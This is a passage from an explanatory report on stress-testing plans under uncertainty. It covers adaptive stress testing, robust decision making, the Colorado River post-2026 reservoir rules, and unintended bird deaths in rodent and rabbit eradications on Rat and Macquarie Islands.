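Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, applied the method to software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path for the autopilot. The search chose the winds and a series of 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles. A failure was a turn whose stated length did not match its geometry. Each method had 5,000 runs:

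| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | run 61 |
| Cross-entropy method, which shifts its sampling towards the worst runs so far | 24 | run 249 |
| Random waypoints | 5 | run 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |

Most of the method's apparent gain over random sampling, about 900-fold based on the count of 4,394 failures, came from repetition. Once the search found a failure, it kept trying small variations to make the failure more probable. Many of the failures involved two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some differed only slightly. The number of distinct faults that the engineers had to fix would be a better measure.

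The database routes produced no failures, which suggests that the fault rarely affects the routes aircraft normally use. The fault may still be worth fixing. In one example, two waypoints less than 500 feet apart produced a turn that ran about three nautical miles past its intended end. Having the software reject waypoints that are too close together would be an easy way to avoid such errors.

### When the probabilities are wrong

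The likeliest failure depends on the disturbance model. All three rainfall models below make one year in ten dry on average, and the year before the plan starts is normal:

| Rainfall model | Dry, dry | Dry, normal, dry, normal, dry |
|---|---|---|
| Independent years | 1.0% | 0.081% |
| Persistent droughts | 2.7% | 0.011% |
| A dry year never follows another | 0 | 0.14% |

In the third model, the plan can fail only through the slow decline. If that model is right, a manager who trusted the first model would prepare for a sudden drought that does not occur.

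The aircraft researchers had radar data from the whole national airspace to estimate their probabilities. A reservoir manager may have 50 years of rainfall records, which is too little to rule out persistent droughts. The tester should therefore repeat the search under every disturbance model that fits the records and keep the failures from each. If experts cannot agree on probabilities at all, the tester needs a search that does not use them, which the next section describes.

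### When the simulator is wrong

A search for extreme outcomes can easily exploit a fault in the simulator. Some ACAS X failures depended on the simulator leaving out the warning about nearby traffic that real pilots receive well before the first instruction. That warning makes sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less likely. A fault can also hide failures. No search of the faulty wildfire simulator could have found a disaster in which fire spread east or south.

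To check a failure, the tester can replay it and ask someone who knows the river or forest whether each disturbance is physically possible. The tester then runs the same disturbances through the validation model. This means transferring the actual rainfall or fish survival values rather than the random seed, which will probably produce different weather in a different program. A failure that occurs in both models deserves more attention, but if the plan fails in only one, the tester needs to find out which difference between the models caused this.

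Detailed models may be too slow to search directly. With the full wildfire simulator, a search of 2,000 runs could occupy one computer for 19 months. Two recent methods search a cheaper model and correct it with results from the real target:

- Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, learn from a small number of expensive tests where the cheap model misjudges the risk. In driving and robotics tasks, they found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.
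- *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts where a plan will fail. The tester retrains it during testing if there are enough results, or reweights its predictions if there are few. A poor initial network can still slow the process down.

For a forest or fishery, the resource-intensive target of the search would usually be the detailed validation model, because trying to cause failures in the real ecosystem would be unacceptable.

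### Finding the same failure again

The reward does not depend on variety, so a search can return the same failure mode indefinitely. In the reservoir example, the simplest remedy is to describe the mode already found and exclude it. If the tester forbids two dry years in a row, the most likely remaining failure is a five-year sequence of dry, normal, dry, normal, dry.

This requires a good description of the mode. If the tester excluded only the exact path "dry, dry", the search would return "normal, dry, dry" next. The thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* proposes generating descriptions automatically with genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate descriptions to find a readable one for disturbances that reliably lead to failure. For the slow decline, the description might be "three dry years in five, none of them consecutive". The thesis also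 proposes learning a distribution over all failures, from which the tester can draw many different examples.

Parashar and colleagues' method spreads the tests out from the start by rewarding coverage of different failure modes, and it also favours realistic cases. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the most difficult conditions and spreads tests evenly if those reveal nothing. That fallback would help with the reservoir, where a tester who tried only the longest droughts would miss the slow decline.

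A search can also get stuck on one kind of failure and miss a more likely one, so it helps to repeat the search with a different algorithm. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained three algorithms to steer two simulated ships into the path of a third, which had a collision avoidance system. In one traffic situation, only the algorithm with the lowest overall success rate found a collision, because it tried a much sharper turn. In another, only the other two found collisions.

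### Repairs that fit only the tests

Fixing a failure found by a search may prevent only that failure. Suppose the reservoir's manager arranges to buy 1 unit of water in any dry year that directly follows another. The revised plan no longer fails in any of the nine most likely failure cases, as long as the remaining years are normal. A tester who reran only those cases would report that the problem was solved, but the plan still fails in 2.3 percent of new ten-year runs, partly because the slow decline never triggers a purchase.

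A better repair is to base purchases on the amount of water instead of the pattern of weather. If the manager buys 1 unit whenever the reservoir is 1 unit short, the failure rate falls to 1.4 percent. Testing the two repairs on the cases that led to the first one could not have shown this difference, because both pass them.

The remedy is to keep separate cases for discovery and confirmation. The tester searches for failures and repairs the plan using only the discovery cases, then finalises the plan and the definition of failure before looking at results from the confirmation cases. In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, for example, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared ways of organising the work of language-model agents, which complete tasks using software tools. Adding a planning step and a checking step raised the success rate by 3.75 percentage points over the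 basic method on 40 discovery tasks, but gave no advantage on 40 new tasks.

Their procedure can also end without a claim, for example if the pattern it found in the discovery tasks changes too much when the tester resamples them. This safeguard is useful because a tester under pressure to report something may otherwise keep searching the same data until a pattern appears. But Xu, Sun and colleagues caution that 40 confirmation tasks are too few to detect modest effects, so they may have missed a real advantage.

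*Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting* found similar evidence in water management. It tested operating rules for Folsom Reservoir in California on daily flows resampled from a reconstruction of the river's distant past. Rules chosen by their performance on separate validation flows balanced water supply and flood risk better on flows that were not used to choose them.

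Simulated weather is easy to generate, so a tester can create new confirmation cases after every repair. Historical records are harder to replace. If a river has had only one severe drought and the manager used it to repair the plan, that drought can no longer serve as an independent test. Some confirmation cases should come from the validation model, in case the repair depends on an error in the simulator.

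Testers also have to restart the search after a repair. Sitorus and colleagues trained a search algorithm that caused collisions in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When they changed the ship's collision avoidance system so that it turned left instead of right, the same algorithm caused only 19. After more training against both versions, the algorithm caused 55 collisions with each, so most of the apparent improvement came from using an outdated search.

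### Use on environmental plans

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply adaptive stress testing to an environmental management plan. Sitorus and colleagues list uses in cars, aerospace and, more recently, shipping, so the recommendation in the conservation white paper still rests on evidence from vehicles.

Fisheries may be the easiest place to start, because their operating models already contain most of what is needed for the search. A search could choose survey errors, excess catches and poor breeding year by year, looking for the most likely combination that pushes the stock below its limit. A differential version of the search could compare a proposed catch rule with the current one, including late amendments like those to the Pacific bluefin rules.

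The benefit would depend on how rare the failures are. If a catch rule has a 5 percent risk of breaching its limit, 1,000 ordinary rollouts will contain about 50 failures, which scientists can sort into modes without a special search. Adaptive stress testing should be more useful for very rare disasters, such as a dam overflowing or a species losing its last population, and for simulators too slow to run thousands of times.

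Software is becoming less of an obstacle. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that works with any simulator with the two standard reinforcement learning commands, one to reset the environment and one to advance it by a step. Testers can use it to search for failures or to feed a plan false observations, such as a water level that is higher than the true one. A false reading would not affect the fixed reservoir plan, but a learned plan that sets releases by the water level might release too much.

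Gimitest also supports metamorphic testing, which checks how a plan's results change when its inputs change. This is useful when nobody knows the right action. A water manager may not know the best release for a given day, but extra inflow in a dry year should not make the town run out of water sooner. If it does in the simulator, the tester has found a fault in either the plan or the simulator without estimating any probabilities.

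## Stress-testing when the probabilities are disputed

Adaptive stress testing needs a probability for every disturbance, but there are no universally accepted probabilities for the Colorado River. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the river's largest dams, has invested in better flow predictions since 2004. According to the bureau's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the predictions have improved only a little, and long-term projections still vary widely. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts can't agree on the model or on the probabilities.

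When the probabilities are disputed, a single failure rate can make a plan look safer or riskier than it is. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), on decision making under deep uncertainty, explains that managers will have overlooked plausible dangers if river conditions turn out worse than the assumed futures, and will have made expensive, unnecessary cuts if conditions turn out better.

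### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed a way to test plans without first agreeing on probabilities. Robust decision making has five steps:

1. Managers propose several plans and define failure.
2. Analysts run every plan in hundreds or thousands of assumed futures. Each future combines particular values of whatever is in dispute, such as rainfall, demand or how fast a species breeds.
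3. They mark each run as a pass or a failure. The share of futures in which a plan passes is one common measure of its robustness.
4. They look for a few conditions that describe most of the failures. This step is called scenario discovery.
5. Managers change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again, or choose a plan that already copes.

People discuss probability only after the fourth step, when they consider whether the conditions that would make a plan fail are likely enough to worry about. This is easier than agreeing on a forecast for the whole river. If everyone thinks a ten-year drought of a certain severity is a serious possibility, they can reject a plan that would fail in it, even if some put the chance at 10 percent and others at 50.

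### Scenario discovery

Analysts judge a description of the failures by two measures:

coverage = failures that fit the description / all failures
density = failures that fit the description / all futures that fit the description

Low coverage means that the description misses many failures. Low density means that it includes many futures in which the plan works.

The reservoir example is small enough that the plan can be tested in every possible future. Over ten years there are 1,024 sequences of dry and normal years. If the reservoir starts full, the plan fails the shared test in 911 of them.

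| Description | Sequences that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dry years in a row | 520 | 520 | 57% | 100% |
| Two dry years in a row | 880 | 880 | 97% | 100% |
| At least three dry years in total | 968 | 902 | 99% | 93% |

The second description is clearly better than the first. It misses only 31 failures, all of them cases of the slow decline. The third description includes every slow decline but also 66 sequences that the plan survives. Density has to be compared with the overall share of failures. The plan fails in 89 percent of all sequences, so the third description's density of 93 percent is only slightly better than that of sequences chosen at random.

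Real studies have more variables, so analysts use an algorithm, commonly the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, such as the wettest 5 percent, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box. Trimming usually raises density and lowers coverage, and the analyst decides where to stop. A short description is often worth some loss of accuracy, because managers need to recognise the conditions when they see them.

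### Decision scaling

Decision scaling, which the water engineer Casey Brown and colleagues developed, starts by finding the changes in climate that would make a plan fail. Analysts change the simulated climate in small steps, for example by making it one degree warmer or 5 percent drier, and test the plan at each step. The results form a map of the climates in which the plan works and those in which it fails. Analysts use climate models, historical records and tree rings only after this, to judge the plausibility of the climates that cause failure. When new climate projections come out, analysts can place them on the same map without testing the plan again.

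Suppose the reservoir's manager accepts a 10 percent chance of shortage within ten years. If years are independent, the plan stays within that limit as long as fewer than about 11 percent of years are dry. If 10 percent of years are dry but dry years tend to cluster, the plan stays within the limit only if the chance of one dry year following another is below about 12 percent.

One year in ten is dry at present, so the plan has almost no margin. Over 50 years, the difference between 10 and 11 percent is half a dry year, far too small to detect in the records. The manager therefore has good reason to look for a sturdier plan, even without deciding which rainfall model is right.

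### The Colorado River study of 2012

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states and Mexico. Its main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, farther downstream behind Hoover Dam. Planners measure the river's water in millions of acre-feet (a million acre-feet is about 1.2 cubic kilometres).

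The Bureau first used these methods in its 2012 Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study, with help from RAND. The study combined 1,959 flow sequences with six projections of demand and two assumptions about the reservoir rules after 2026, which gave 23,508 futures. For the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada), failure meant Lake Mead falling below 1,000 feet above sea level. For the four Upper Basin states, it meant less than 75 million acre-feet flowing past Lee Ferry in ten years.

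RAND's 2013 report on the work found that Lake Mead was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its driest eight years averaged less than 13 million. The river has since been drier than that. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) puts the average natural flow (the flow without dams and withdrawals) at 12.4 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2024. Both reservoirs reached record lows in August 2026, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026).

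The 2012 study had identified a real danger without assigning it a probability, but this knowledge did not lead to strong enough rules. The Bureau of Reclamation now says that the probabilistic forecasts in its earlier planning did not convey the actual risks and contributed to insufficient protection against the drought.

### The tests for rules after 2026

The main rules for running the two reservoirs date from 2007 and expire in 2026. To test possible replacements, the Bureau of Reclamation assembled 400 flow sequences from five sources:

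- 36 sequences that replay the flows recorded since 1988 from different starting years
- 64 sequences from climate models
- 100 sequences in which the river keeps getting drier and its flow varies more
- 50 sequences that reshuffle the years of a severe drought in the late sixteenth century
- 150 sequences that combine older climate projections with the pattern of wet and dry spells from before modern records

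The Bureau chose the last 200 with an algorithm that repeatedly adds the sequence least like those already selected, which fills gaps in the range of conditions. In the draft analysis, the Bureau ran each sequence from three starting storage levels, or 1,200 runs per plan. It carried out more than 100 analyses covering 17 subjects, including water deliveries, hydropower and air quality.

The main failure level for Lake Powell was 3,500 feet, 10 feet above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam stops generating electricity and may no longer release water reliably. For Lake Mead it was 975 feet, 25 feet above the lowest level at which Hoover Dam can generate electricity. A plan passed in a given future only if the lake always stayed above its failure level.

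The plans came from many groups, including tribes, states and conservation organisations. The Bureau of Reclamation also published a web tool that let anyone design a plan and test it in thousands of possible futures. By November 2025, the tool had 791 registered users, who had created 356 plans. The Bureau says the tool played a major role in shaping the Maximum Operational Flexibility plan.

### What the tests showed

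The table gives the largest yearly cut in deliveries to the Lower Basin and Mexico under each plan, in millions of acre-feet. The pass rates cover 2027 to 2039. The last column gives an average flow in millions of acre-feet a year. If the flow averaged that much or less, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet at least once between 2027 and 2036.

| Plan | Largest cut | Powell passes | Mead passes | Flow at which Powell probably fails |
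|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven, cuts by legal priority | 2.1 | 35% | 69% | 12.5 |
| Supply Driven, proportional cuts | 2.1 | 35% | 81% | 12.5 |
| Preferred plan, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

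Plans with larger cuts generally did better, but how much water each plan releases from Powell also matters. The preferred plan allows larger cuts than Enhanced Coordination but protects Powell less because it sends more water downstream.

In Sentinel Colorado, the water scientist Brad Udall proposed raising the Supply Driven plan's largest cut from 2.1 to 3 or 4 million acre-feet, which he argued would make it perform much like the two most protective plans. The larger cut should help Lake Mead but would probably do less for Lake Powell, because the plan sets Powell's releases mainly as 65 percent of the river's average flow over three years. The Bureau could check these effects by changing the cuts and running the plan again, which is the fifth step of robust decision making.

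The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, so the Supply Driven plan would probably fail at Powell if recent conditions continued. The preferred plan would probably fail only if the average fell to 10.1 million. The Bureau of Reclamation considers this reasonably unlikely because the river has never been that dry for ten years. But the historical record is weak reassurance, since the Bureau estimates that 2017 to 2026 will average about 11.5 million, a new low.

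The thresholds alone can also give the wrong ranking. Basic Coordination has a safer-looking threshold than the Supply Driven plan, but it passed the Powell test in 19 percent of futures, compared with 35 percent for Supply Driven. The different periods may explain part of this. The thresholds' reliance on average flow may also contribute, because ten-year periods with the same average can contain very different droughts.

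The method for choosing thresholds is also too lenient for plans that rarely fail. In the draft analysis, the Bureau of Reclamation used PRIM on one flow measure at a time and set each threshold so that about 90 percent of the futures predicted to pass did pass. This guards against false reassurance. But Maximum Operational Flexibility kept Powell above 3,500 feet in 94 percent of futures, so predicting that it always passes would be right 94 percent of the time while identifying none of the failures (a coverage of zero). Publishing coverage and density beside each threshold would show how much of the failure it captures.

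In the driest group of futures, where flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet a year, no plan protected Lake Mead well. Even under the three most protective plans, the lake was below 975 feet in 49 to 59 percent of months.

### What the government had decided by December 2026

The seven states did not agree on a long-term plan. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* records that the government adopted the preferred plan's framework on August 21, 2026, along with rules for 2027 and 2028. The rules require the Lower Basin to use 1.25 million acre-feet less each year. Western Water's *The Decision* (2026) gives Arizona's share as 760,000 acre-feet, California's as 440,000 and Nevada's as 50,000. Eos reports that the Upper Basin states face no cuts.

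The framework is not yet a complete plan, because it sets limits within which officials will write new rules, normally every two years until 2036. To test it, the Bureau had to assume what the later rules would be, so the 58 percent pass rate for Powell applies to only one possible set of them.

The final decision also differs from the version the Bureau tested. According to Holland & Hart's *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines* (2026), the government adopted a maximum cut of 3 million acre-feet for the Lower Basin states but not the further 600,000 or so the analysis had assigned to Mexico. Mexico may still agree to reductions in separate talks. If it doesn't, the published pass rates probably overstate the protection in very dry years.

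The tests can show how much protection a cut provides, but not who should bear it. Nevada was the first state to sue over the federal Colorado River plan (Rodas 2026, *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds Over Colorado River*). It argues that a flawed analysis threatens to put the shortages on the three Lower Basin states (Law360, *Nevada Challenges Feds' Plan For Colorado River Shortages*). Arizona asked to join the case in October (Casanova 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*), and in early November the federal government asked for more time to respond to Arizona (Klepp 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

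### Objections and replies

Treating a pass rate of 58 percent as a probability gives every future the same weight, which can be misleading. The reservoir plan fails in 89 percent of the 1,024 sequences, but if years are independent and one in ten is dry, it fails only 8.4 percent of the time. Weighting the sequences equally amounts to assuming that half of all years are dry.

The Bureau of Reclamation says it uses the percentages to rank plans, not to estimate their likelihood of success. But a ranking can also depend on the mix of futures. For Lake Mead, the Supply Driven plan with proportional cuts beat Maximum Operational Flexibility by 81 percent to 77, and a slightly different mix could reverse the order. For Lake Powell, the same plans scored 35 and 94 percent, an order much harder to reverse. If one plan passes in every future where another does, and in some others too, no weighting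 of the futures can rank it lower. Analysts can check for this directly, and can report results separately for wetter and drier futures, as the Bureau did, so that readers can apply their own weights.

Choosing which futures to test is a judgement. Before choosing from the 5,600 sequences in its largest source, the Bureau of Reclamation removed 996 very wet ones because it doubted such high flows. Someone who expects wetter decades could object that this makes every plan look worse. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports the opposite concern, that the flow estimates do not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change.

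The range as a whole gives little support to the second complaint. In at least half of the sequences, the worst droughts lasting two to twenty years are drier than any of the same length on record. Some ten-year averages are 42 percent below the driest observed. In comments published by Audubon (2026), a coalition of conservation groups praised the draft for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover. But the main tests varied only the river's flow and, in the draft, the starting storage, so a plan could pass in all 400 futures and still fail because of something the tests did not vary. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) examined different levels of Upper Basin demand separately.

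Planning for the worst case can also waste water and money. Under Maximum Operational Flexibility, cuts can begin when the system's main reservoirs are still 80 percent full. If wet years follow, farmers will have left fields unplanted unnecessarily, although the saved water remains available unless it evaporates or spills. Planning only for the driest futures would require very large cuts, and the tests suggest even these would not keep Lake Mead safe.

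Robust decision making, however, lets managers accept failure in the harshest futures and choose a plan that works in most of the others, rather than plan for the worst case. Rules that increase cuts in water use as storage falls also limit the waste, because users give up the most water only when the reservoirs are low.

Managers can also calculate how likely the bad futures must be before extra protection is justified. For the reservoir, it was justified if the persistent-drought model was given a weight above about 13 percent. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is above 13 percent.

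### When to use this approach

Robust decision making is a better choice than adaptive stress testing when the people involved dispute the probabilities, especially for long-term changes such as warming or growing demand, which past frequencies do little to predict. It is also useful for comparing several plans, because it tests them all against the same futures.

Testing a plan against a random set of futures is less useful for finding rare combinations of events. If a failure occurs in one future in 10,000, a random set of 400 has only about a 4 percent chance of including it. A directed search is more likely to find such a failure, if someone can defend the probabilities of the individual events.

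Experts often disagree about the long-term climate but agree on the short-term variation within each assumed climate. A tester can then combine the methods by finding the climates in which a plan is vulnerable and searching for the most likely failure in each.

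## Looking for side effects on people and ecosystems

A plan can pass every test described so far and still do serious harm, because the tests count only failures that someone has defined and modeled. Suppose the imaginary reservoir releases cold water from near its bottom, and the cold stops fish downstream from breeding. The reservoir model doesn't include fish or water temperature, so no number of rollouts could reveal the problem. Simulating harsher droughts would not reveal it either, because the harm happens in ordinary years.

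A side effect is a consequence that the plan's objective does not count. Some side effects are already in the model and only need reporting, like the wetland's shortages when total deliveries were the measure of success. Effects on the fish are harder to find, because someone has to think of them before a model can include them.

### How to search

Nobody can be sure that a list of side effects is complete, but managers can at least search in an orderly way:

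1. Trace what each action touches. Start with what it changes directly, list what eats, uses or depends on that, and follow the chain for several steps. A dam release changes the river's temperature and silt as well as its volume.
2. Ask the people affected, including residents and field staff, before settling what the model will cover. At the herring workshops, some participants cared most about local depletion, which the models could not represent.
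3. Compare the plan with earlier interventions of the same kind, and find out what else happened besides the intended result.
4. Run broader ecosystem models that include species outside the objective.
5. Decide what to monitor. Harms that would be severe, or that the earlier steps disagree about, come first. Each needs a measurement from before the plan starts and a limit, as a known harm would.

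Earlier interventions are a useful but unreliable guide to side effects. Conservationists often clear rats and mice from islands by dropping bait from helicopters. The usual poison, brodifacoum, stops blood from clotting and also kills birds. On South Georgia, more skuas and pintails died than expected, but fewer gulls and giant petrels, according to the Government of South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands (2017). On Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific, Pitt, Berentsen and colleagues found more poison in many parts of the food web than they had expected (*Non-target species mortality and the measurement of brodifacoum rodenticide residues*).

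Trials with harmless bait can also miss vulnerable species. Horn, Greene and Elliott (2021), in *Eradication of mice from Antipodes Island, New Zealand*, report that such trials correctly predicted some deaths among pipits but not the poisoning of two kinds of parakeet. The managers had left nearby pest-free islands unbaited as a refuge for land birds, and the affected species had recovered by the summer of 2018. A refuge is a good precaution because it can protect species that nobody knew were at risk.

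Published accounts of eradications often leave out deaths among other species. A clean record may therefore mean only that nobody looked.

### Gulls and eagles on Rat Island

Rats reached Rat Island, in Alaska's Aleutian chain, from a shipwreck in 1780, and the island's burrow-nesting seabirds disappeared. In October 2008 the US Fish and Wildlife Service and two conservation groups dropped about 46 tonnes of brodifacoum bait on its 2,800 hectares. The bait worked, and in 2010 they declared the island free of rats.

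The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service forecast side effects in *Restoring Wildlife Habitat on Rat Island* (2007). For each kind of bird, the agency estimated how much poison would kill it and how likely it was to eat bait or poisoned animals. A gull would have about an even chance of dying if bait made up 10 to 20 percent of its food for a day, and the agency concluded that some gulls would probably die. Scientific American's *Did the Rat Island restoration effort kill 41 bald eagles?* quotes the agency's conclusion that some bald eagles might be exposed but were "unlikely to die".

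In 2009 field crews found about 422 dead birds. The partners commissioned an inquiry, which Salmon and Paul (2010), in *The Rat Island Rat Eradication Project*, wrote up for a council of American ornithological societies:

| | Found dead | Laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucous-winged gulls | 320 | poison implicated in 24 of 34 tested |
| Bald eagles | 46 | lethal levels in 12 of 16 tested |
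| 25 other species | 54 | poisoning confirmed in 3 birds |

Only 22 eagles were known to live on the island. KUCB's *Eagles and gulls casualty of rat-eradication project* suggests that the plentiful food had attracted eagles from other islands. A count of resident eagles was therefore the wrong basis for a forecast, because dying rats and gulls can attract scavengers from elsewhere. The number of birds the operation killed is unknown, because some carcasses may have rotted or washed away and nobody knew how many birds would have died that winter anyway.

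Salmon and Paul concluded that the main cause was the decision to abandon the planned bait rates. The crews put out too much bait too quickly. Salmon and Paul reckoned that the forecast must have assumed rates of 17 kilograms per hectare near the coast, where rats are most numerous, and 8 inland. Averaged over the island's map area, 46 tonnes is about 16 kilograms per hectare, which is close to the coastal rate. The birds were therefore exposed to a different baiting plan from the one the agency had assessed.

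The objective helps to explain this, because nothing in its definition of success discouraged using extra bait. An eradication fails if even a few rats survive to breed, so extra bait looks like a sensible precaution. Outside advisers called even the lowest baiting rate in an earlier proposal "prodigious", but they thought extra bait was a good thing in principle.

In its forecast, the agency stated that 88 percent of the rats in a trial had died underground, out of reach of scavenging birds. Salmon and Paul report that only 60 percent were in burrows. The other 28 percent were under vegetation, where a gull or an eagle might well find them. In an earlier trial with a different poison, about three-quarters of the carcasses that researchers found were in plain view. That figure is probably too high, because visible carcasses are easier to find, but the planners should still have taken it as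 a reason to doubt the 88 percent.

The inquiry also found poor records of how people made decisions, no apparent routine for checking calculations and too little follow-up on the reviewers' advice. One trial report gave the death rate of radio-tagged sparrows as 66 percent, although 6 deaths among 15 birds is 40 percent.

Salmon and Paul did not judge whether the operation was worth the deaths. By 2010 song sparrows had already increased. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *South Farallon Islands Invasive House Mouse Eradication Project* (2019), a later plan to remove mice from islands off California, has appendices that describe a trial of scaring gulls away and a separate assessment of the risk to them.

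### Cats, rabbits and a virus on Macquarie Island

On Rat Island the harm spread through poisoned food, but removing a predator can also cause harm by letting its prey multiply. People had introduced cats, rabbits, rats and mice to Macquarie Island, between Tasmania and Antarctica. In the 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year. Managers used the myxoma virus to cut the rabbit population from about 130,000 in 1978 to below 20,000 in the 1980s, and the plants recovered. They then removed the cats, killing the last one in 2000.

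Rabbit numbers rose again. In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) used rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images, and attributed the rise to the removal of the cats. By 2007 the vegetation had changed on nearly 40 percent of the island, with moderate to severe change on almost 20 percent, according to innovations-report's *While the cat's away*. Bergstrom and colleagues estimated that further action would cost more than A$24 million.

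Dowding, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, disputed this explanation, arguing mainly that the virus had been failing at the same time. Supplies became irregular in 1999, and the last batch, made in 2000, expired in 2002. The original models recorded the virus only as present or absent, so they could not show this decline.

Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats could have controlled the rabbits. Bergstrom and colleagues had calculated that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits a year, but 2,000 female rabbits can produce almost 40,000 young a year. Rabbits had also established themselves on the island after cats had been there for about 60 years. The A$24 million was not an extra cost of removing the cats, because managers had always intended to deal with the rabbits and rodents once they had the techniques.

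Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* that the first rabbits arrived when cats had plenty of seabirds to eat instead. They also reran their analysis to include the number of rabbits that staff had shot with virus-coated pellets each year. Removing the cats still accounted for about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits, depending on the population estimates used, and they called the effect of the virus small.

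That last claim is doubtful. The coefficient looks small (−0.00034, on a logarithmic scale) because it is the effect of hitting a single rabbit. The coefficient for the absence of cats is 0.165 on the same scale, so ending a programme of about 485 hits a year would have the same estimated effect as removing every cat. The two causes are also hard to separate in the data, because the analysis treated the virus as almost absent from 2003, which leaves only 2001 and 2002 as years with a working virus and no cats.

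Both changes probably contributed, but nobody can say how much each did. A tester would not have needed to know, because on either account rabbits were likely to increase if the cats and the virus both disappeared. In the 1996 plan for removing the cats, the planners recognised that rabbits might increase and budgeted for the virus, but they did not know that its production would end. They could have tested the plan with the virus missing, as fisheries scientists test a catch rule with its survey missing.

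Neither side thought managers should have left the cats alone. In 2000, grey petrels bred on the island for the first time in more than 80 years. Bergstrom and colleagues argued that managers could have found other controls, and money for them, much sooner if they had expected the effect on rabbits.

### Planning the next eradication

The Tasmanian parks service began planning to remove the rabbits, rats and mice in late 2004. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, explains that the service decided to target all three together because the same bait would work on them. This also avoided another period in which removing one pest might benefit the others.

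The project needed about 30 permits and approvals. In trials over five years, staff tested which animals would eat the bait and how penguins reacted to helicopters at different heights. They chose to bait in winter, when many native birds are away.

Bad weather stopped the baiting in 2010 after crews had covered about 8 percent of the island. Staff then found 960 dead birds. The environmental impact statement had predicted some deaths, but so many birds died, particularly threatened giant petrels, that the Australian and Tasmanian governments reviewed the project. The reviewers concluded that abandoning the project would do more harm than continuing it with more protection for the birds.

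*Non-Target Species Management for the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (Springer and Carmichael, 2012) describes the changes. In February 2011, after a separate risk assessment, the team released a second virus that infects only rabbits. It killed 80 to 90 percent of them within three months, so there would be far fewer poisoned carcasses for birds to eat. Baiting also started earlier, so that most skuas would leave before many rabbits had died of poison, and crews searched for and buried carcasses.

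| | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Bait spread | 25 tonnes | 305 tonnes |
| Kelp gulls found dead | 385 | 603 |
| Giant petrels found dead | 323 | 439 |
| Skuas found dead | 230 | 282 |
| All birds found dead | 960 | 1,464 |
| Dead birds per hectare baited | 0.93 | 0.11 |

Springer gives most of the credit to the rabbit virus, because scavengers had already reached most of the carcasses that crews buried. The figures per hectare probably exaggerate the improvement. Gulls and petrels can fly in from anywhere on the island, so the bait laid on 8 percent of it in 2010 may have poisoned birds from the rest. The deaths in 2010 also left fewer birds to poison in 2011. Still, the changes as a group almost certainly helped, because deaths rose by only half when the amount of bait rose twelvefold, even though crews searched harder the second time.

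The team declared success in 2014. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub reports that the breeding population of northern giant petrels has returned to its pre-baiting level. In 2016, BirdLife Australia moved eight kinds of seabird to lower threat categories.

### Ensemble ecosystem modelling

Ecologists often know who eats whom on an island but not how strongly each species affects the others. A single food-web model would hide this uncertainty behind one set of guesses. Ensemble ecosystem modelling uses thousands of sets. A common form of the model is:

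dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ (rᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Nⱼ)

Nᵢ is the abundance of species i, rᵢ is its growth rate without the others, and aᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on it. The food web gives the sign of each aᵢⱼ. For example, cats have a negative effect on rabbits, and rabbits a positive effect on cats. The modeller then:

1. draws the sizes of all the effects and growth rates at random
2. discards any model that conflicts with what people know, such as one in which a species that has lived on the island for a century quickly dies out
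3. repeats this until thousands of models remain
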